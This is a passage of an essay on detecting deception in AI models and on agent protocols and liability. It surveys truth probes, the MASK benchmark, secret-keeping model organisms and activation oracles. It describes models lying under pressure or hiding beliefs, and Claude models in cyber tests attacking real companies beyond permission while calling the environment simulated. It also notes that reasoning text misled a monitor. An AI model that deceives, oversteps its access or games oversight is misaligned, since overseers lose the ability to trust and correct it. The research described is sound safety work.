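These calculations assume that the probe measures deception. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to separate true sentences from false ones using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such a classifier could fail on sentences containing "not", which suggests that it was not detecting truth in general.

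Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels. They turned each question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no, and looked for a probe that gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋ adding up to 1, with one of them close to 0. The fitting minimises

```
(p₊ + p₋ − 1)²  +  min(p₊, p₋)²
```

Many features besides truth satisfy this condition. For example, a probe could give probability 1 to "yes" whenever a question mentions breakfast, and to "no" whenever it does not. Both terms would then be zero, although the probe ignores the truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that the same is possible with any yes-or-no feature of a question, and found that the method sometimes picked out an irrelevant one.

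Labels do not necessarily solve this problem. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models on a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model earns a reward for telling an ally the bit and for telling a rival the opposite. Jayabahu fitted a truth probe on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. For a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that lied to the rival in every test, the AUROC was 0.006, where 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. The probe's scores still separated the two classes almost perfectly, but in reverse, so the low AUROC does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe.

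In conversations with allies, however, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted on those conversations could be reading either. With rivals the two are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit has an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the game calls for. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on both kinds of conversation, it identified the true bit perfectly.

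The weather agent Dov presents the same difficulty. A probe fitted only on days when Dov's gauge and radar agree might read either.

The perfect result shows that the activations contain the bit, but not that the model believes it. The game's prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu makes no claim about whether the model believes or uses the information. The successful probe also had about twice as many examples. A good score on honest answers guarantees little. In a further experiment, two probes of Llama-3.1-8B both made no errors with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

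More varied training data helps. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) includes statements for which the truth differs from what the user expects, and reports that a probe trained on all its domains does about as well in each as the best single probe. This result does not show how well such a probe would do in a domain its makers had not thought of. Even an accurate probe may not read the part of the network that produces the deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that success at detecting deception can occur without success at controlling it, so a good detector may not meet the requirement that the model use what the probe reads.

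### Asking with and without pressure

Researchers can avoid using activations by comparing what a model says in different situations. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for 30 models with about 1,500 hand-written examples. Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for a press statement that needs a better figure. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, two more questions ask about it indirectly.

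Ren and colleagues count a model's neutral answers as its belief if they agree with one another. They record a lie if the model's answer under pressure contradicts that belief, and no lie if the model evades the question or its neutral answers vary. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and the resulting verdicts matched those of human checkers in 86.4 per cent of a sample.

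The models, which date from early 2025 or before, lied in between 26.6 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0 per cent (Grok 2) of cases, and none was plainly honest in more than 46 per cent. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation of training computation was 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong would have made these models look more honest. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its replies agreed with their verdicts in 83.6 per cent of cases.

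MASK applies the rewording test systematically and separates lies from ignorance. But it would count Dov as honest, because Dov reports the gauge reading to everyone, with or without pressure. It also assumes that pressure doesn't change what the model believes.

### Who can label a lie?

MASK, probes and any other lie detector need correctly labelled lies for training or testing. A labeller must know what the model believed when it answered, which is what the detector is meant to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, call this the main obstacle to progress. They are most concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to get something, and argue that researchers lack examples of it that they can confidently label.

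The Liars' Bench dataset uses a typical labelling rule. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply is labelled a lie if the researchers instructed the model to deceive and the model got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. The rule relies on the assumption that the instruction changed only what the model said.

Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning until they gave it strong contrary evidence or a prompt close to a jailbreak. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its claim was an honest mistake, and a perfect lie detector should not flag it. A researcher who had labelled the claim a lie would then wrongly count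 the detector's result as an error.

Fiction causes a different problem, because an actor who speaks a false line is not lying to the audience. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also wrote stage directions, such as "I snap to attention". When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, most of the models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than real users' prompts. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts.

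Some false answers may be closer to reflexes than to plans. Smith and colleagues compare them to an opossum playing dead, which misleads predators without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a response to the name. To tell a reflex from a plan, researchers can vary what the listener seems to know. For example, a dog may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it needs to go out, it probably isn't trying to change the owner's mind.

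In another case, a user told Google's Gemma 3 27B that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter and then often explained that it had done so on purpose. A grader who looked only at the letter would record a deception even when Gemma had immediately disclosed it.

Smith and colleagues considered several remedies. Researchers could stop requiring intent and look for any statement the model believes to be false, but they would still have to know what it believes. They could train a particular belief into a model, but would then have to check that the training had worked. They could also study models that act as well as talk, because an action may contradict a statement more convincingly than another statement does. This last approach is promising, but it works for animals partly because we know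 they want food and safety, and researchers are often unsure what a language model wants.

None of this shows that lie detectors fail. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, a probe trained on simple, instructed lies might also detect strategic ones, but demonstrating this would require labelled examples of strategic lies.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues tried to create such examples. They trained two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen to produce 13 "model organisms", which are models given a deliberate fault for researchers to study. One treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another does badly on mathematics questions in English and denies that too.

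They first wrote instructions that described the secret and had the original model answer about 2,000 questions under them. After another model had tidied up the answers, they removed the instructions and trained the original model on the questions and answers, so the trained model keeps the secret without being told to.

These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In one example, a user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery". The model reasons that the user is female and uses the feminine form, *allée*. When the user asks directly, the model reasons that it knows the user is female but should deny it, and then does so. Cooney and colleagues also checked that the belief affected tasks outside the training data. They found little evidence of such beliefs in seven families of earlier model organisms, so some detectors may have failed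 in past studies because there were no lies to detect.

They then compared four detectors. The first is a language model that reads the chain of thought. The second is the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The third asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after its answer and measures the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". The fourth is a new probe that reads the activations while the model responds to a follow-up question about whether it lied.

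When prompts told models to lie about trivia, all four detectors worked fairly well, and across 31 models they tended to work better on the more capable ones. The three detectors that do not read the chain of thought had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies by the original Qwen models. On the model organisms, which were trained to keep secrets, the two older methods fell to 0.52 and 0.50, about the same as guessing, and the new probe fell to 0.65. The detector that reads the chain of thought reached 0.82 on the model organisms.

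That last figure overstates how well the method works, because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning, which favored a detector that reads the reasoning. They call this circular, since proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. A model that hid its belief everywhere could not have been included in the test set.

Detectors may also weaken when developers train models against them. As of June 2026, Cooney and colleagues concluded that lie detectors could not support confident claims about what a model believes, though a detector with a moderate signal might still help auditors who combine it with other evidence.

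### Does the written reasoning tell the whole story?

A chain of thought is easier to read than activations, but it also consists of statements by the model. Researchers test it by adding hints to questions. For example, they might add a note to a multiple-choice question saying that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches its answer from C to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

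The results vary greatly with the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in its reasoning 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

Similar gaps appear without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies on standard questions, such as when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently for each. A booking assistant would show this fault if it argued that room 12 is quieter than room 7 and, when asked the reverse, that room 7 is quieter. Models trained to reason at length did better, but not perfectly.

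Such an omission is not necessarily insincere. People often misjudge what influenced their decisions, and a model may likewise give an honest but wrong account of what influenced its answer. The hint test shows that the reasoning leaves out a cause, but not that the model knew of the cause and concealed it.

### Can a model report on its own activations?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from Anthropic, addresses the separate question of whether a model could give a correct account of its internal states. To count as introspective, a self-report had to be accurate and depend on the internal state it described. That dependence had to run through the network's internals, so the model could not work out its state by rereading its own words. The model also had to register the state as its own before reporting it, but Lindsey has only indirect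 evidence that this happens.

To test this, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it prepared to talk about a word such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for the concept. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations, told the model that researchers might have injected a thought, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before the word appeared in its answer and also named the concept.

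Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more likely to say yes to anything.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to sincerity because it concerns what a model meant to say. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense, and the model afterwards called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as its own choice. Its report about its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, and Lindsey could make that report false by changing them.

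In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test on large open models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably identify it, and their guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and traced the ability largely to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. According to *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), developers can train part of this ability directly, even in a model with 7 billion parameters.

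Injecting a concept into a model avoids some of the labelling problem, because researchers know what they put in. But a concept is not a belief, and a model that can report its state may still not do so.

### Asking a second model

Researchers can put their questions to another model instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations. The software records an activation v from the model under study and adds it to the oracle's own activation h at a reserved place in the question, after scaling it to the same length:

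```
h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖
```

The oracle learns from about a million questions with known answers, such as whether a film review is positive, what instructions an assistant has, or which words came just before.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that conceal information. Some of these models give hints about a secret word but never output it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examines the model's internals. On a task with hidden coded instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52. It matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks, although it had not been trained on activations from any model that conceals information.

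This is the closest anyone has come to the thought log that Chalmers proposed, but a language model writes the log. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers on safety tasks were too vague to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle's answer leaves out, so an answer that does not mention deception is weak evidence of honesty.

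In November 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle directly whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. It also asked with the two options reversed, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last. Oracles trained by Karvonen's recipe learn to answer questions about texts and instructions, but none of their training examples has a label for what the model believed. Their answers about belief therefore go beyond their training and must be checked independently.

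### Did Claude think it was in a simulation?

Anthropic had to make such a judgment after its models attacked real companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a secret text. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked a password that Claude used to enter a security firm's database.

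Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. Either it believed this and was mistaken, however carelessly, or the statements were insincere. In July, Anthropic took the statements largely at face value. In September, it wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

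Anthropic first examined Mythos 5's reasoning as it worked. In that reasoning, the model described 72 per cent of the results it received as part of the simulation and clearly recognised only 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. Anthropic then showed the same results one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task. This difference is as consistent with self-deception or habit as it is with lying.

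Next, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to upload the package, the model admitted that they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published the package, it admitted this in almost none. The rate rose again to about 40 per cent after the software condensed the transcript to save space. Across a set of such questions, the model admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of answers, but in 27 per cent when Anthropic told it that the answer was a private note no operator would read.

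The private note is good evidence that the answers depended on who would read them, but it does not show which answer was sincere, since the promise of privacy could suggest that there was something to admit. Anthropic also pressed the model when it had conceded a small chance of harm. In 56 per cent of these cases, the model withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated. Anthropic concluded that at least one of the contradictory answers could not be an honest report. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the model might have changed its estimate when asked to think again, just as Avi might change its belief about the rain between two messages.

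Anthropic also rewound Mythos 5 to the moment before it committed to the upload, changed the evidence in front of it, and ran it again many times, which no outside observer of Avi or Dov can do with them.

| Evidence added before the decision | Model says the target may be real | Model acts outside the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 11% | about 45% |
| Signs of a real system | about 88% | about 45% |
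| Signs of a simulation | almost never | about 45% |

The evidence changed the model's statements but not its actions. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Whether the target was real therefore affected its actions to some extent. As with the umbrella, going ahead shows only that the model's confidence that the target was real stayed below some unknown threshold. It may have assigned a fairly high probability to a real target and still gone ahead.

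The last kind of evidence came from inside the network, where Anthropic used a tool that, like an activation oracle, turns activations into paragraphs of text. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tool's text indicated that the environment was real. A second tool found words of doubt, such as "perhaps", active at 11.6 per cent of positions when the model called its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. Anthropic calls these results weak, partly because the first tool's text is sometimes fabricated. Even a correct reading might show only that the model had represented how real a web page looked, not that it had judged the page to be real.

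Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that its stated confidence was "perhaps not genuine". Anthropic relied most on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with them, although both depend on the model's honesty. Both can also mislead automatic monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it could.

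A belief was easier to identify in Claude Opus 4.7. It attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic questioned it, Opus 4.7 said in 89 per cent of its answers that the company was real, and in 75 per cent that Opus 4.7 had permission to enter the system. Its behaviour was consistent with those answers. It continued in 69 per cent of runs without added proof that the company was real, and in 67 per cent with it. After a notice that access was not permitted, it continued in 23 per cent of runs, and in most of those it only read pages, which was harmless. It stopped in every run after a direct message from the operator.

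But when Anthropic asked who had given permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it did not. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the attack, the question of permission came up in the model's reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of runs. Opus 4.7 may have believed all along that it had permission, or it may have formed a view only when asked.

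## What do agent systems in use rely on instead of checking beliefs?

A business whose agent deals with strangers' agents relies mostly on rules about the form and order of messages and, when a message turns out to be false, on the company that runs the agent that sent it. The business can't question, rewind or rerun those agents. Anthropic could do all three with its own model, Mythos 5, and still could not settle what the model believed.

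### What became of FIPA's conformance test

In 2002 FIPA left conformance testing to later work. In 2004 it listed semantics among its continuing work, but it does not appear to have published a test of whether an agent believes what it tells others. According to Agent Communications Vault's *FIPA-ACL Specifications*, the IEEE Computer Society absorbed FIPA in 2005, and the 2002 documents are still the reference versions.

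Many programmers encountered FIPA's language through JADE, which did not enforce the language's definitions unless they installed France Télécom's add-on. A JADE programmer attaches a performative such as INFORM to a message, and the receiving program uses that label to pick out the messages it is waiting for. JADE has ready-made code for FIPA's standard conversations. In the "contract net", a manager announces a task, other agents make proposals or refuse, and the manager accepts some proposals. JADE passes any message that arrives out of sequence to a separate routine, but it does not check whether an agent that makes a proposal intends to do the task.

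*A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) reports that FIPA's language stayed mostly in academic and defence projects. It attributes this to the complexity of managing shared vocabularies and to wordy message encodings, not to the lack of a test for agents' beliefs. Programmers who used performatives only as labels had little need for such a test.

Users of Jason, the AgentSpeak interpreter whose message types come from KQML, seem to have the same habit. Christie, Singh and Chopra write in *Argus* (2025) that programmers wrap everything in "tell" and hope that the content makes the meaning clear. A message that gives a price might be an offer, a report of a past sale, a current bid or a forecast, and "tell" fits all of them. Singh is the critic who challenged FIPA in 1997. He and his colleagues give no count of programs to support the claim, but it matches what Labrou and colleagues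 had expected in the 1990s.

### A weather report in A2A

Agents built on language models now have their own protocols. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects independent agents, in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and a minor update followed in May. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A then moved to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects a model to tools and data.

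The A2A specification makes "opaque execution" a guiding principle, meaning that agents cooperate without access to one another's internal state, memory or tools. Singh saw this lack of access as an obstacle to enforcement, but it is now a design goal. Companies want it for the same reason the hotel withheld its source code.

In the specification's first worked example, a client asks about today's weather and receives a completed task that contains a report. If Dov used A2A on the day of the sprinkler, its reply might look like this:

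```
{ "task": {
    "id": "tuesday-17",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
    "artifacts": [ { "artifactId": "r1",
                     "parts": [ { "text": "It is raining." } ] } ] } }
```

An "artifact" is whatever the task produced. Avi's honest mistake would have exactly the same form.

| | What A2A's rules settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Format | which fields a reply has | what the words in it mean |
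| Identity | which internet domain the reply came from | whether its owner deserves trust |
| Task state | that a completed task accepts no more messages | whether the agent did the work properly |
| Kind of act | whether the client or the agent is speaking | whether the text is a report, a forecast or a promise |
| Content | whether it is text, a file, a link or data | whether it is true and whether the agent believes it |

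The agent itself sets the task's state, so "completed" is one more statement that the client has to take on trust.

Developers can test everything in the middle column. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for the foundation, that an agent now causes an error if it sends a status update before the task. The project has a web tool that displays an agent's raw messages with a validation report, and a kit for testing A2A implementations against one another. A2A is testable largely because its designers left out the conditions that FIPA could not test.

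Version 1.0 of A2A also sets exact rules for signing an agent's "card", the public file that describes what the agent can do and where to reach it. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. As Ghumare points out, the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The card lists the agent's skills by name, with tags and examples, but A2A does not define what these mean. A hotel could sign a card that advertises "honest room advice", and the signature would be valid whether or not the advice was honest.

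### Hints from a server that may lie

The Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the protocol's current version on 28 July 2026. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a model calls a tool named "get_weather", and the server returns a temperature and a description. The server can publish a schema requiring, for instance, that the temperature be a number. The client can then reject "warm", but a reading of 22.5 degrees would pass this check even on a freezing day. The protocol's documentation calls the server's stated name "self-reported and unverified" and restricts it to uses such as display and logging.

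MCP's designers met a version of FIPA's problem when they let servers describe their own tools. A server can mark a tool as read-only, meaning that it changes nothing, so the client may skip asking the user for confirmation. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The designers decided to call every such description a "hint", which clients must distrust unless it comes from a trusted server.

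According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), a server can claim that a tool is read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The post's test for each proposed label is therefore whether it is a hint or a contract. If a label is useful only when it is true, its proposers want a contract, which something other than the label has to enforce.

FIPA faced the same choice between advice and requirement. MCP's approach works better because its labels describe what a tool does. A client can run the tool in a sandbox, a closed environment that prevents it from deleting the user's files, whatever the server claimed. However, a sandbox cannot prevent a weather server from returning a false temperature.

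### Should messages state their meaning again?

Several recent papers criticise the new protocols for what they leave out. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts FIPA's explicit performatives with agents that converse in ordinary language. "The window is open" could be a statement of fact, a request to close it or a warning about the cold, and the receiver has to work out which. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that A2A and MCP standardise how messages are packaged but do not manage what their contents mean. It makes a similar complaint about FIPA, whose messages could name a shared vocabulary but did not ensure that both sides understood it the same way.

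*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) argues that the meaning of today's messages lies in the models that interpret them, and lists as a limitation that nobody can verify what a tool's description means. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, in which A2A has a semantic layer that aligns the agents' intentions. The three layers in the A2A specification are a data model, a list of operations and a set of transport formats, so that alignment has to come from the agents.

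IBM's Agent Communication Protocol was a modern candidate for reviving performatives. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes it as an heir to FIPA's language, with message types such as propose, accept, reject and counter. But the protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and an A2A message records only whether the client or the agent sent it.

Christie and colleagues would not bring back the old list. They cite a catalogue of English speech-act verbs with 70 kinds of assertion and 56 kinds of directive, and argue that no committee can foresee the meanings every application needs. They are right about offers and forecasts, which have different consequences if they turn out wrong. But this debate is about misunderstanding. If Dov had to label its message "inform", customers would know that it was reporting rain, but not whether it believed the report.

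### Private beliefs and public protocols

Argus keeps Jason's beliefs, goals and plans but replaces its message types with protocols that developers write for each application. A protocol for selling a lamp might contain these messages:

```
Buyer  -> Seller: ask   [out ID key, out item]
Seller -> Buyer:  quote [in ID key, in item, out price]
Buyer  -> Seller: order [in ID key, in item, in price, out address]
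```

"Out" marks information that a message introduces, and "in" marks information that its sender must already have sent or received. The key identifies the transaction. Each agent has an adapter, software that checks every message against the protocol.

Suppose the seller quotes $5 and then tries to quote $8 under the same ID. The seller's adapter blocks the second quote because the price already has a value. If a dishonest seller bypasses its own adapter, the buyer's adapter rejects the second quote because its price conflicts with the first, and the buyer needs no access to the seller's program to check this.

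Argus divides an agent's beliefs into a "local state", which consists of the messages it has sent and received, and an "internal state", which holds everything else, such as what the lamp cost the seller. The adapter checks only the local state. In Christie and colleagues' main example, a professor's agent stores the solutions to an exam privately. The stored solutions don't affect what the agent may send until it passes one to the teaching assistant, after which it cannot send a different solution to the same question. Permission to send therefore depends on a record that the other party partly shares, rather than on private beliefs as in FIPA.

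The adapter can therefore catch missing information and some contradictions, but not made-up information. Christie and colleagues also modelled a health-care standard for ordering laboratory tests. The laboratory's agent cannot report results until it has received an order and details of a specimen, but it could then make up the results. The protocol also doesn't make a quote binding, because the seller can open a new transaction with a new ID and quote $8 there. Christie and colleagues leave commitments to a separate layer. Dov would pass every check as long as it sent each customer one report.

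### An airline answers for its chatbot

Courts have long dealt with false statements by companies, and can often do so without deciding what anyone believed. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought tickets at the ordinary price and claimed the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy, explained on another page of the website, excluded claims made after travel.

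In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. A screenshot of the chatbot conversation and the airline's policy were enough to prove that the answer was wrong. The tribunal awarded Moffatt the difference in fares, 650.88 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

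Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The decision comes from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts, but legislators have since written the same idea into law. A 2024 Utah statute bars a business accused of breaking consumer-protection law from using the defense that generative AI made the statement. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

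This duty is weaker than a commitment to the truth, because Air Canada might have escaped liability by proving that it had taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.

### Who made the statement?

The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as the airline's. Some philosophers reach a similar result by asking what an assertion is. *AI Assertion*, by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, argues that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it deals with can sanction it, since assertion is a social practice with rules. A network trained only to continue text fails the first requirement. A model trained further to give correct answers may meet it but, in their view, still fails the second. However, people can use such a model to make assertions by proxy, much as a company does through a press officer.

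Butlin and Viebahn's view implies that the chatbot asserted nothing to Moffatt, whatever its activations represented, because nobody can hold it to account. FIPA also denied that some speakers perform the act they appear to perform, but its reason was that they lacked the belief that the act requires.

A passenger cannot sanction the chatbot by retraining it, as a developer arguably can, and it is unclear whether the chatbot has anything to lose. The proxy account has a different problem, because a press officer normally delivers a message that someone in the company has approved, and probably nobody at Air Canada had approved a 90-day period for claims. In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne take the case for chatbot assertion more seriously. They reject both the proxy account and the idea that users merely pretend that the chatbot is asserting something, and propose a middle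 category, "proto-assertion", based on the way children gradually learn to assert.

A passenger who wants a refund doesn't need to settle this debate, because the claim is against the airline. The debate matters more when no company can be made to pay. For example, an A2A client can establish which domain sent a message, but that doesn't help it recover money if the domain belongs to a shell company with no assets.

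### Where the law still asks about belief

As with the seller's false quotes, lying can remain profitable when the liar only has to compensate victims and most of them never claim. A court would have to add a penalty to remove the profit, but courts usually impose such penalties only for conduct worse than carelessness.

Belief matters again when a court has to decide whether a false statement was fraudulent. In the English case *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. The second condition is nearly the same as violating FIPA's sincerity condition. When a program makes the statement, courts have to decide whose belief counts.

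In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the buyers' side argued that the seller must have known the price was a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the software's programmer had known, because the software was deterministic and did only what it had been programmed to do. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court likewise examined the company's state of mind rather than the network's. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host faced accusations of embezzlement, and the host lost partly because nothing showed that anyone at OpenAI knew the statement was false or likely to be.

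Examining the beliefs of the people behind the program works for Dov, whose owner set it up to mislead customers. It works less well for the assistant that recommends the more expensive room 12 while its activations represent room 7 as quieter. If training produced this behaviour and nobody at the hotel or the developer noticed, a court would find no person who held a dishonest belief. The guest could still sue for negligence, but would have to prove that room 7 was quieter and show how much money the lost sleep was worth.
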